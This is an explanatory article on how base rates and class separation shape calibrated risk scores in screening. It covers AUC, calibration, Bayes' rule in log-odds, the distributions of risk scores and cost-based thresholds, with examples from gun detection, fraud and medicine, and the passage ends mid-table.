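# How base rate and class separation shape calibrated risk scores in high-stakes screening

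## Risk scores, base rates and calibration

Screening is the examination of a large population to find the few members that belong to a class of interest, such as subway passengers carrying a gun or card payments made with a stolen number. Statisticians call the members of that class positives and all others negatives. A binary classifier is a procedure, now usually a machine-learning model, that uses the evidence about a case to estimate which of the two classes it belongs to. Many classifiers give this estimate as a probability, or risk score, and leave the decision to act to a separate rule or to a person. How useful a high score or an alarm is depends largely on how common positives are and how different their evidence looks from that of negatives.

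### Signals and flags

A case's signal (x) is a single number that summarizes the raw evidence about it. In a metal detector, the signal is the size of a disturbance in a magnetic field; in a fraud model, it may be a weighted sum of facts about a payment. Positives tend to have higher signals than negatives, but the two groups overlap. For example, a laptop can disturb the field more than a small pistol does. Histograms of the two groups' signals therefore form two overlapping humps.

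The base rate (φ), also called prevalence, is the share of the screened population that is positive. The separation (δ) is the distance between the centres of the two classes' distributions, in standard deviations. A cutoff halfway between the centres misclassifies 31% of each class at a separation of 1 and about 7% at a separation of 3.

The equal-variance normal model is a common simplification that treats both humps as normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. It is an approximation, because real signals can be skewed or have long tails, but researchers build on similar models. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026), a method for detecting discrimination in police stops, starts from a risk signal that is normally distributed within each of two groups, the guilty and the innocent.

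The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is a standard measure of how well a signal separates the classes. It is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen positive than for a randomly chosen negative. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Under the equal-variance normal model, the difference between the two signals is normal with mean δ and standard deviation √2, so the AUC depends only on δ and equals the standard normal cumulative probability at δ/√2. Separations of 1, 2 and 3 give AUCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98.

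Acting on a score requires a threshold (t), a probability above which the system flags a case for a search, a block or an investigation. Three proportions, each with a different denominator, describe the result. Recall is the share of all positives that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of all negatives that it flags. The hit rate, called precision in machine learning, is the share of flagged cases that are positive.

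### One screen in counts

Suppose a screen covers 100,000 people, of whom 100 are positive. It catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 people flagged, 90 are positive, a hit rate of about 1.8%, so more than 98% of the alarms are false. The screen still separates the classes well. Under the equal-variance normal model, 90% recall with a 5% false positive rate requires a separation of 2.9, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.98. The flagged group is about a twentieth of the population but contains nine-tenths of the positives, and a person who isn't flagged has only about one chance in 9,500 of being positive.

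The 90% recall is the share of positive people the screen flags, but it is often misread as the chance that a flagged person is positive. The 5% false positive rate is the share of the 99,900 innocent people who are flagged, and another common mistake is to read it as the share of alarms that are false. For half the alarms to be right at the same recall, the screen could wrongly flag only 90 of those 99,900 people, a false positive rate of 0.09%.

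### Bayes' rule in odds and log-odds

The same arithmetic is shorter in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence among positives divided by its probability among negatives. In the screen above, the prior odds are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A flag is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely for a positive as for a negative. Multiplying the prior odds by 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 999, or 1 to 55.5, which is again a probability of 1.8%.

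Turing (2015) called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a declassified paper from the Second World War, and explained it with invented mortality figures. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two-thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of the men who die of something else. For a man who died in bed, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by a factor of 8/3 gives odds of 2 to 3 that he died of heart failure.

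Codebreakers had to multiply thousands of such factors, so they added the logarithms instead. Turing's unit was the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. Death in bed adds 4.3 decibans to the evidence for heart failure, a father who died of it adds 3.8, and a bedroom on the ground floor adds 10. Including the prior odds of −6 decibans gives a total of 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1. Turing notes that the addition is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another within each class.

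The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and modern work mostly uses the natural logarithm. In the 100,000-person screen, a flagged person's log-odds are −6.91 from the base rate plus 2.89 from the flag, or −4.02. The base rate adds the same constant to everyone's log-odds, so if positives became ten times rarer, every person's log-odds would fall by about 2.3, whatever their signal.

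A flag is also a crude summary of the evidence, because its likelihood ratio of 18 is an average over everyone above the line. The ratio for one exact signal is the height of the positives' curve at that point divided by the height of the negatives' curve. Under the equal-variance normal model, a person exactly on the line has a ratio of only 1.7 and a risk of 0.17%, while a person with the average positive's signal has a ratio of 72 and a risk of about 7%. The risk distribution is the spread of these risks over the whole screened population, and φ and δ together determine its shape.

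### Calibration and discrimination

These percentages are useful only if they match what happens. If a score (p) is calibrated, 5% of all cases scored 5% are positive. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) formally defines calibration as the requirement that, for every value v the predictor produces, the expected outcome among cases with predicted value v equals v.

Calibrated scores add up to the correct number of positives. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration more broadly, as requiring that the predictions over a given set of events add up to the number that occur. The sum gives the number of events but doesn't identify which ones will occur. An agency that plans to search everyone above some calibrated score can add up their scores to learn roughly how many weapons to expect. Over the whole population,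 the scores must average out to the base rate, which limits how many people can have high scores. If 0.1% of people are positive, no more than one person in 500 can have a calibrated score of 50% or higher.

Calibration alone does not make a score informative. Give each of the 100,000 people a score of 0.1% and the scores are perfectly calibrated, since 0.1% of the people who received that score are positive. They are also useless for choosing whom to search. They lack discrimination, the ability to give positives higher scores than negatives, which is what the AUC measures. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) makes the distinction exact by splitting a classifier's mean squared error:

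mean squared error = variance of the outcome − sharpness + miscalibration

Sharpness is the part of the variation in outcomes that the scores account for. The constant score has no miscalibration and no sharpness, so its error equals the variance, here 0.000999. Suppose instead that the screen finds nine in ten positives, and that everyone it flags gets a score of 1.8% and everyone else gets 0.01%. These scores are also calibrated, and they reduce the error by 1.5%, to 0.000984. When positives are this rare, the overall error is almost the same with a good screen as with none.

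A seller who reports only a calibration statistic could thus be selling a score that does not distinguish high-risk cases from low-risk ones. In the comparison of classifiers in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a dummy that always predicts the base rate has an average rank of 2.07 on a calibration statistic, near the top, and 20.53 on AUC, near the bottom. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) finds that, on finite data, under the calibration measures then in use, a forecaster who always reports the base rate gets an expected error at least as low as one who reports the true probability of each case.

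The opposite failure, good ranking with wrong probabilities, is easy to produce. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but the probabilities would then be so low that advanced surgery would not be recommended even for women at extremely high risk. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) took 5,000 simulated cases with known probabilities and halved or doubled the log-odds. All three versions had an AUC of 0.825, but only the original was calibrated. Doubling the log-odds, for example, turns a true probability of 90% into a stated 98.8%.

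Two models with nearly equal AUCs can select very different numbers of people for treatment if one is poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of ten-year heart risk that earlier researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice the 110 selected by QRISK2-2011.

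Checking calibration requires known outcomes, which are seldom available for everyone screened. Police learn whether a pedestrian had a weapon only if they search, and a benefits office learns of fraud mostly where it investigates. This is called the selective labels problem. The known outcomes come from cases that someone chose to check, and those cases may differ from the rest even at the same score.

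### The same signals at two base rates

AUC compares positives with negatives one pair at a time, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. Once recall and the false positive rate are fixed, the hit rate depends almost entirely on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues show both facts with simulated data. They drew signals for 100 positives and 100 negatives from normal curves 1.5 standard deviations apart, then made a second dataset by repeating each negative 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1% without changing the signals. The AUC was 0.866 in both datasets (the curves themselves imply 0.856, and the difference is sampling variation). Average precision, a mean of the hit rate over successive levels of recall, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

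The fall is steeper at a single threshold. Flagging everyone whose signal exceeds the positives' mean gives a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 6.7% on those curves. The hit rate, meaning the share of flagged people who are positive, is then 88% at a base rate of 50% but 7% at a base rate of 1%.

A prior shift, in which the base rate changes but each class's signal distribution does not, also spoils calibration. A person at the positives' mean has a likelihood ratio of 3.1, which means a risk of 75% in the first population and 3% in the second. A model built in the first population and used unaltered in the second would still give this person a risk of 75%. If only the base rate has changed, subtracting a constant from every log-odds corrects the problem. But Baygin and colleagues caution that the signal distributions rarely stay fixed when prevalence changes, because the mix of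 cases and the conditions of measurement may change too.

In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues disagree with researchers who conclude that AUC is misleading for rare events and should be replaced by measures based on the hit rate. They argue that AUC is a clear measure of ranking and that the rarity of the event does not change it, but they concede that no AUC value shows that a model is useful. For screening, this concession matters more than their defence of AUC, because an AUC without a base rate does not show whether most alarms will be right or nearly all of them wrong.

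### Why the errors matter

Most people screened are negatives, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. In the 100,000-person example, the screen wrongly flags 4,995 people and misses 10. Repeated screening also raises each person's chance of a false alarm. If a commuter faces a 5% chance each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty days is 64%. But if something the commuter always carries causes the alarm, it may sound every day.

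Screening is high-stakes when a mistake in either direction can do serious harm. Omnilert sells software that looks for guns in school security footage. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a student holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and safety staff cancelled it at 7:06, but the principal reported it to a police officer at 7:17 and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. According to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), officers held four teenagers at gunpoint and handcuffed them, and the software had put the probability of a firearm at 90%.

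One false alarm cannot show whether that 90% was calibrated. Testing that requires knowing what share of all alerts with that score involved a real gun. The system's wider record is still discouraging. It searches images from some 9,500 cameras, and The Banner reported, citing a state inspector general's findings, that it had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which needed a police response. That figure is not quite a hit rate, because Matthews notes that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look.

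Omnilert also faces a suit for allegedly failing to detect a gun. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old schoolmate, and the complaint alleges that the software was running but did not detect the handgun before the first shot. No court has established this. The complaint cites camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility, all of which affect class separation. A gun outside the camera's view gives the same signal as no gun, so lowering the threshold would add false alarms without detecting it.

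## How two numbers fix the distribution of calibrated scores

Each value of the signal implies a probability of being in the positive class. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derived the distribution of these probabilities across a population when the signal is normally distributed within each class. They called it a discriminant distribution and used it to infer the thresholds behind police searches. When the signal also has the same variance in both classes, the base rate φ and the class separation δ determine the entire distribution.

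### From a signal to a probability

The model has four parameters: the base rate φ, the mean signal of each class and their common standard deviation. We can reduce these to two by subtracting the negatives' mean from every signal and dividing by the standard deviation, which changes the signal's scale but not any case's probability of being positive. On the new scale, negatives have mean 0, positives have mean δ, and both classes have standard deviation 1. Any two populations with the same φ and δ therefore have the same risk distribution, even if one signal is a voltage and the other is a weighted sum of facts about a payment.

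At signal x, the likelihood ratio is

exp(−(x − δ)²/2) ÷ exp(−x²/2) = exp(δx − δ²/2)

Multiplying by the prior odds, φ/(1 − φ), gives the posterior odds. Converting those odds to a probability gives

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(−δx + δ²/2))

A signal halfway between the two means, x = δ/2, makes the exponent zero. That signal is equally likely in either class, so the person's risk stays at the base rate. Each standard deviation increase in the signal multiplies the odds by e^δ, which is about 2.7 at a separation of 1 and 20 at a separation of 3.

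Because p rises with x, ranking people by probability gives the same order as ranking them by signal, so the AUC of the scores is also Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) gives an equivalent formula for a predictor in a logistic regression, where δ is the coefficient multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation within each class. A predictor with a large coefficient can therefore separate the classes poorly if nearly everyone has the same value of it.

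To find how many people score above a threshold t, first find the signal that corresponds to it:

x_t = δ/2 + (log-odds of t − log-odds of φ)/δ

The normal curve then gives the rest:

- share of positives above t = Φ(δ − x_t)
- share of negatives above t = Φ(−x_t)
- share of everyone above t = φ × Φ(δ − x_t) + (1 − φ) × Φ(−x_t)
- mean score above t = φ × Φ(δ − x_t) ÷ share of everyone above t

Since the scores are calibrated, the mean score above t is also the hit rate when everyone above t is flagged.

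A simulation in *Integrating the Predictiveness of a Marker with Its Performance as a Classifier* (Pepe, Feng and colleagues, 2007) provides a check on the formulas. Each man in a prostate cancer trial was given an invented test result, drawn from normal curves two standard deviations apart, and 4.7% of the men had high-grade cancer. The formulas predict that 57% of the men with high-grade cancer, 3.5% of the others and 6.0% of all the men would be above a risk threshold of 20%. The simulated figures were 60%, 3.7% and 6.3%, and the paper's confidence intervals for all three include the predicted values.

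### Two humps on the log-odds scale

The formula for p looks simpler in log-odds:

log-odds of p = log-odds of φ + δx − δ²/2

The log-odds are linear in x, so they are normally distributed within each class, as x is. Negatives' signals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their log-odds have standard deviation δ and a mean δ²/2 below the log-odds of the base rate. Positives' signals average δ instead of 0, which raises their mean log-odds by δ², to δ²/2 above the log-odds of the base rate. The standard deviation is the same. The population's log-odds are a mixture of these two normal distributions, with weights 1 − φ for negatives and φ for positives.

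Changing φ shifts both humps along the scale by the same amount and changes their relative sizes, but not their widths or the distance between them. Increasing δ moves the humps apart faster than it widens them, because the distance between their centres is δ² and the width of each is proportional to δ.

Suppose the positive class is rare, with a base rate of 0.1%, and the separation is 2, which gives an AUC of 0.92. In Turing's decibans, everyone starts at −30 and a score of 50% corresponds to 0, so a positive needs evidence worth 30 decibans to reach 50%. The evidence about a positive averages 8.7 decibans, with a standard deviation that is also 8.7. Thirty decibans is 2.45 standard deviations above that average, and only 0.7% of positives have evidence that strong.

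### The mean and the gap

Two facts hold for calibrated scores of any distribution, normal signals or not. Let f(p) be the share of the population with score p. Calibration requires a fraction p of those people to be positive, so they contribute p × f(p) to the total share of positives. Summing over all scores gives the base rate on one side and the mean score on the other:

mean of p = φ

The second fact concerns the difference between the classes' mean scores. People with score p make up a share p × f(p)/φ of all positives, so the mean score among positives is the mean of p² divided by φ. The mean of p² is φ² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the scores over the whole population. Hence:

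mean score of positives = φ + Var(p)/φ

mean score of negatives = φ − Var(p)/(1 − φ)

gap between them = Var(p) / (φ(1 − φ))

Stern (2023) derives this identity for medical risk models, where the gap is called the "coefficient of discrimination". The denominator, φ(1 − φ), is the variance of the outcome. It is also the largest variance that calibrated scores can have, and they reach it only if every positive scores 100% and every negative 0%. The gap therefore runs from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

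The gap between the positives' and negatives' mean scores also equals the proportion by which calibrated scores reduce the mean squared error, compared with giving everyone the base rate. In the 100,000-person screen, scoring people by flag alone gives the positives a mean score of 1.59% and the negatives 0.10%, so the gap is 1.5 percentage points and the error falls by 1.5%. If the screen had reported each person's exact risk, the gap would be 22 points under the equal-variance normal model. Reducing the signal to a yes or no lost most of the information, even though the flag catches nine-tenths of the positives.

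### Nine distributions

The table applies the formulas to three base rates and to separations of 1, 2 and 3 (AUCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98).

| φ | δ | Median score of negatives | Median score of positives | Gap between mean scores (points) | Positives above 50% | Everyone above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 38% | 62% | 20 | 69% | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 12% | 88% | 55 | 84% | 50% |
| 50% | 3 | 1.1% | 99% | 80 | 93% | 50% |
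| 3% | 1 | 1.8% | 4.9% | 4.2 | 0.15% | 0.008% |
| 3% | 2 | 0.42% | 19% | 27 | 23% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 3 | 0.034% | 74% | 60 | 63% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.061% | 0.16% | 0.17 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.014% | 0.73% | 3.4 | 0.71% | 0.0011% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.0011% | 8.3% | 24 | 21% | 0.028% |

At a base rate of 50% and a separation of 1, the scores form one broad hump centred on 0.5. Past a separation of about 1.15 the hump splits in two, and by 2 the scores cluster towards 0 and 1. At a base rate of 0.1%, nearly all the scores are close to 0, and better separation mainly lowers the negatives' scores and extends a thin tail towards higher scores.

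An AUC of 0.92 does not determine how high the scores are. All three rows with a separation of 2 have that AUC, but the share of positives scoring above 50% is 84% in the first, 23% in the second, and less than 1% in the third. In the third, the median positive has a score of 0.73%, which is seven times the base rate, yet more than 99% of searches of people with that score would find nothing. In a population of 100,000, about one person would score above 50%, although calibration alone would allow up to 200.

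In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) shows that for half of all flags to be right, a flag must be 32 times as likely for a positive as for a negative when the base rate is 3%, 99 times as likely when it is 1%, and 999 times as likely when it is 0.1%. Pollanen estimates that the tools American courts use before trial achieve ratios of about 2 to 6 when predicting violent rearrest, and proves that recalibrating a tool cannot raise these ratios, because rescaling the scores leaves the same people above each cutoff.

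The wall is less absolute in the normal model than Pollanen's name for it suggests. The likelihood ratio at x grows without limit as x rises, so most flags are correct if the cutoff is high enough, but raising the cutoff lowers recall. At a base rate of 3% and a separation of 1, 56% of the people who score above 50% are positive, but these positives are only 0.15% of all positives.

### The predictiveness curve

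Histograms display rare-class distributions badly because one tall bar next to zero hides the tail. Pepe and colleagues recommend the predictiveness curve, which orders people from lowest to highest risk and plots each person's risk against their percentile. Stern (2009), in *The Risk Distribution Curve and Its Derivatives*, points out that this is the ordinary cumulative distribution with its axes exchanged. A useless model would produce a horizontal line at the base rate φ. Because calibrated scores average φ, the area between the curve and this line is the same above the line as below it.

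Pepe and colleagues plotted the curve for the 5,519 men who had biopsies in the trial, using a real risk model based on prostate-specific antigen, age, a physical examination and any earlier biopsy. The model gave 39% of the men a risk below 2% and 2.2% a risk of 20% or more. The remaining 58.8% were in between, where the score is not enough to decide whether to have a biopsy under the paper's illustrative thresholds. Ninety per cent of the men had risks below 10.4%.

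These figures allow a test of the two-number description on real patients. Pepe and colleagues report an R² of 0.066 for the risk model, and their R² equals the gap between the classes' mean scores. With a base rate of 4.7%, a separation of about 1.04 produces that gap. The equal-variance normal model then predicts that 36% of the men score below 2%, 2.5% score above 20%, and the 90th percentile is 10.6%. All three predictions are close to the observed values, though the calculation did not use the shape of the observed curve. The test is mild because few of the men had high scores and the risk model's AUC is modest.

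Stern (2009) shows the effect of spread alone, using lognormal curves for the ten-year risk of heart disease in American adults. All the curves have a mean of 6.8%. As the spread parameter rises from 0.1 to 0.69 to 1, the AUC rises from 0.53 to 0.70 to 0.765, and the share of people with a risk above 20% rises from zero to 2.8% to 5.6%.

### Why the variances must be equal

If the two classes' signals have different spreads, a higher signal does not always mean a higher risk. Suppose negatives' signals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while positives' have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A signal of 2 is then 3.7 times as likely for a positive as for a negative, but a signal of −4 is 17 times as likely, because the positives' wider curve is higher at both extremes. A rule to search everyone above a certain risk would select people with very high signals and people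 with very low ones.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio contains an x² term whose coefficient is zero only when the variances are equal. Pierson and colleagues state that p always rises with x if and only if the variances are equal. They consider only that case so that a single cutoff on the signal corresponds to a single threshold on the probability.

The restriction is less limiting than it appears, because a calibrated score can serve as its own signal. Researchers in speaker recognition, who judge whether two recordings come from the same voice, have studied what calibration does to log-likelihood ratios. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) starts from the observation that "the LR of the LR is the LR", where LR is the likelihood ratio. So a calibrated likelihood ratio of 10 must be ten times as common among positives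 as among negatives.

Let l be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. At every l, the positives' curve must be e^l times as high as the negatives'. If the negatives' curve is normal with mean m and variance s², multiplying it by e^l and completing the square gives another normal curve with the same variance and a mean of m + s². The new curve must enclose an area of 1, so m must equal −s²/2. The negatives therefore have a mean of −s²/2, the positives have a mean of s²/2, and both have standard deviation s, which is the two-hump picture with s in place of δ. If the scores are calibrated and one class has normal log-odds, equal variance needs no separate assumption.

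In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) trace the result to the statistical work of Turing and I. J. Good, and note that it reappeared in radar theory in 1954. They extend it to more than two classes. They also show that δ²/2, the distance of each hump from the base rate, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classes, a standard measure of how much evidence an average case provides.

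Normality in one class is still an assumption. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer tested its consequences on about ten million comparisons of telephone speech. They write that real systems do not usually show equal spreads in the two classes, but they report in a footnote that theirs did. On a plot where equal variances give a slope of −1, the average over 25 sets of recordings was −0.99. The error rates in those sets correspond to separations from about 1.3 to 3.8, most of the range in the table. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer still advise against calibrating by this method when scores look far from normal.

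In their analysis, any weighted mixture of matched pairs of humps, each pair with its own δ, also satisfies the calibration condition. A screen with good evidence about some people and poor evidence about others would produce such a mixture, which no single δ would describe.

Austin and Steyerberg's data suggest when the normal approximation is likely to work. Among 9,298 patients in Ontario hospitals after heart attacks, age alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759. The equal-variance formula gave 0.790, and a version that allows unequal variances gave 0.760. For a model that combined 33 predictors, the actual AUC was 0.853, and the two formulas gave 0.855 and 0.849. Austin and Steyerberg attribute the better agreement to the combined score being closer to normal than age is. Most modern risk scores also combine many predictors, so the approximation may work well for them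 too. But the AUC averages over all pairs of one person with the outcome and one without, so a correct AUC is weak evidence that the approximation is accurate for the few people with the highest scores.

### Other families of distributions

Statisticians more often describe probabilities with a beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, or with a logit-normal distribution, in which the log-odds of the whole population follow a single normal curve. Pierson and colleagues measured how closely their own family of distributions can approximate these. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of scores. For logit-normal distributions with a standard deviation of up to 3 on the log-odds scale, the best match was always within 0.1. Matches to beta distributions were looser, but within 0.2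 as long as the two beta parameters summed to at least 1.

The logit-normal is a good match when the class is rare because the negatives' hump then contains almost everyone, so the mixture is close to a single normal curve. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) uses a single normal curve and gives an approximate formula for its mean in terms of prevalence and AUC. Replacing the AUC in this formula with Φ(δ/√2) gives exactly the mean of the two-hump mixture.

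A small total variation distance is less reassuring for screening than for describing a whole population. If an agency plans to flag 1% of people, two distributions can be within 0.1 of each other and still differ completely in who makes up that 1%, or in whether anyone's risk is high enough to be flagged.

Medical papers usually report the mean risk and the AUC, which medical statisticians call the c-statistic. In the equal-variance normal model, these two numbers determine the distribution of risks, because the mean is φ and the AUC fixes δ. In *Identification of distributions for risks based on the first moment and c-statistic*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Petkau (2024) prove that the same two numbers also identify a single member of each of the beta, logit-normal and probit-normal families. The probit-normal family uses normal quantiles where the logit-normal family uses log-odds.

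The proof that no two members of a family share both a mean and an AUC uses F(p), the share of the population with a risk of at most p. The mean determines the area under F, and the mean and AUC together determine the area under F². If two different members have the same mean, their F curves have equal areas under them and so must cross. They cross only once, because in these families any two points on a curve determine all of it. Both curves are higher after the crossing than before it, and squaring gives more weight to differences at greater heights. The curve that is higher after the crossing therefore has the larger area under F², so the two members have different AUCs.

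The argument works with the mean but not with the median or mode. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show this by constructing families in which two different distributions share the same AUC and median, or the same AUC and mode. In simulations with means from 1% to 50% and AUCs from 0.51 to 0.99, their software recovered the mean and AUC to within 0.005.

The theorem does not determine which family of distributions to use, and for rare classes that choice can matter more than the base rate or the AUC. At a base rate of 0.1% and an AUC of 0.92, the equal-variance normal model gives positives a mean score of 3.5% and puts 0.7% of them above 50%. With the same inputs, the beta distribution gives positives a mean score of only 0.8% and puts practically none of them above 50%. Stern (2023) expects the beta distribution to be a reasonable approximation to most real risk distributions. The speaker data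 favour normal log-odds, at least in that field. Sadatsafavi and colleagues leave the decision to the investigator and suggest comparing each fitted curve with a histogram of actual scores, where one has been published.

### Does AUC depend on the base rate?

Whether the AUC depends on how common a disease is depends on what is held constant. Textbooks on diagnostic testing treat the two as independent, and Austin and Steyerberg derive this for normal signals. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) holds something different constant and correctly reports that the AUC is "highly dependent on the mean population risk".

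In Stern's example, the risks in one population are spread evenly between 0% and 2%, and in another between 49% and 51%. The ranges are equally wide, so the standard deviation is 0.58 percentage points in both, but the AUC is 0.668 in the first and 0.507 in the second. In the first population, risks range from almost zero to twice the average, so positives come disproportionately from the upper end. In the second, everyone's risk is nearly the same, so positives and negatives have almost identical scores.

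A diagnostic tester has in mind a prior shift, in which the base rate changes but the signal distributions, and therefore the AUC, stay constant. The spread of the scores then has to change. At a separation of 2, the standard deviation of the scores is 37 percentage points when the base rate is 50%, 8.8 points when it is 3%, and 0.58 points when it is 0.1%. The standard deviation in Stern's two populations is also 0.58 points, but with a separation of 2, the AUC is 0.92. To keep the standard deviation at 0.58 points with a base rate of 50%, the separation would have to fall to 0.023 and the AUC to 0.507, the value Stern found.

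A discriminant distribution is a single population risk distribution that generates the scores of both classes, and the formula AUC = Φ(δ/√2) applies to it exactly. The claim in Stern's 2021 paper that the formula does not apply to such distributions is therefore too strong, though it is true of the uniform distributions in the example.

Stern's 2023 paper gives a rule of thumb that the AUC is roughly 0.5 + 0.28 × SD/(φ(1 − φ)), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and φ is the base rate. The rule is accurate for uniform, half-sine and triangular distributions but fails for strongly skewed ones. For example, with a base rate of 3% and a separation of 1, it gives an AUC of 0.84 instead of the correct 0.76.

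Designers of simulations often keep the mix of people and each predictor's effect on the log-odds constant, and change the base rate by adding the same amount to everyone's log-odds. This resembles a prior shift, but a prior shift changes the mix of people by adding or removing positives. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) describes simulated patients for whom the best attainable AUC was 0.80 at an event rate of 10%. With the same predictors and effects, it was between 0.77 and 0.83 at event rates of 3% and 30%.

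The dependence can be much weaker. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) studied models that predict early mortgage repayment. In a calculation with 200,000 loans, raising the intercept enough to multiply every borrower's odds by 5.6 changed the attainable AUC by only 0.0034. Xu also shows that the effect disappears as events become rare. Each person's probability is then nearly proportional to their odds, so multiplying all the odds by the same factor leaves the mix of scores among the positives unchanged.

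In real populations, any of these things can vary. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, warn that a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower recall and a lower false positive rate when used where it is rare. In that case the classes' signals have changed along with the base rate, so correcting φ alone would leave the scores miscalibrated. A separation measured among people already under suspicion may also be wrong for the general public.

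## Where a decision threshold falls on the probability scale

The threshold, t, is the level of risk at which someone searches a bag or opens an investigation. A risk distribution gives the number of people at each level of risk, but it does not show where t should be. An agency can derive t from the harm that each kind of error does, or it can let a staffing limit, a performance target or a software default determine it.

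### The cost rule

Take a person with a calibrated score of p. Flagging them is a mistake if they are negative, which has probability 1 − p. Leaving them alone is a mistake if they are positive, which has probability p. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. The expected cost of flagging is then (1 − p) × C_FA, and the expected cost of not flagging is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

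p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold t. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives an example where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which makes the threshold 0.8. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they don't have to be measured in money.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that, for a calibrated model, the threshold that minimizes expected cost equals the relative cost of a false alarm. This threshold doesn't depend on the base rate φ or the separation δ, because the calculation of p already includes both. The rule therefore gives the same decision for two people with a 2% risk, even if one has a weak signal in a high-crime population and the other has a strong signal in a low-crime one.

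Both costs in the formula are differences. C_FA is how much worse it is to flag a negative than to leave that person alone, and C_miss is how much worse it is to leave a positive alone than to flag them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, apply the rule to pretrial detention, which costs the same whether or not the defendant would have committed a crime. If detaining someone costs one unit and preventing a crime is worth two, releasing a future offender loses two units but saves one. C_miss is therefore one unit, the same as C_FA, and the threshold is 50%. Leaving out the saved detention cost would make C_miss two units and give a threshold of 33%.

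How much harm a miss does also depends on what flagging can achieve. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a side effect as harmful as a heart attack in 1% of patients. The drug does more good than harm only for patients whose risk exceeds 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A search that finds only half of hidden weapons likewise needs a higher threshold, because it prevents less harm.

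When costs differ from case to case, so does the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. The bank should therefore refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate.

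### The matching cut-off on the signal

A walk-through detector responds to a signal, so its operator has to convert the probability threshold t into a machine setting. The conversion formula given earlier, x_t = δ/2 + (log-odds of t − log-odds of φ)/δ, also depends on the base rate φ and the separation δ. The table holds t at 1% and varies φ and δ.

| φ | δ | Signal cut-off | Share of everyone flagged | Recall | Hit rate |
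|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.81 | 0.25% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2.16 | 1.6% | 44% | 2.7% |
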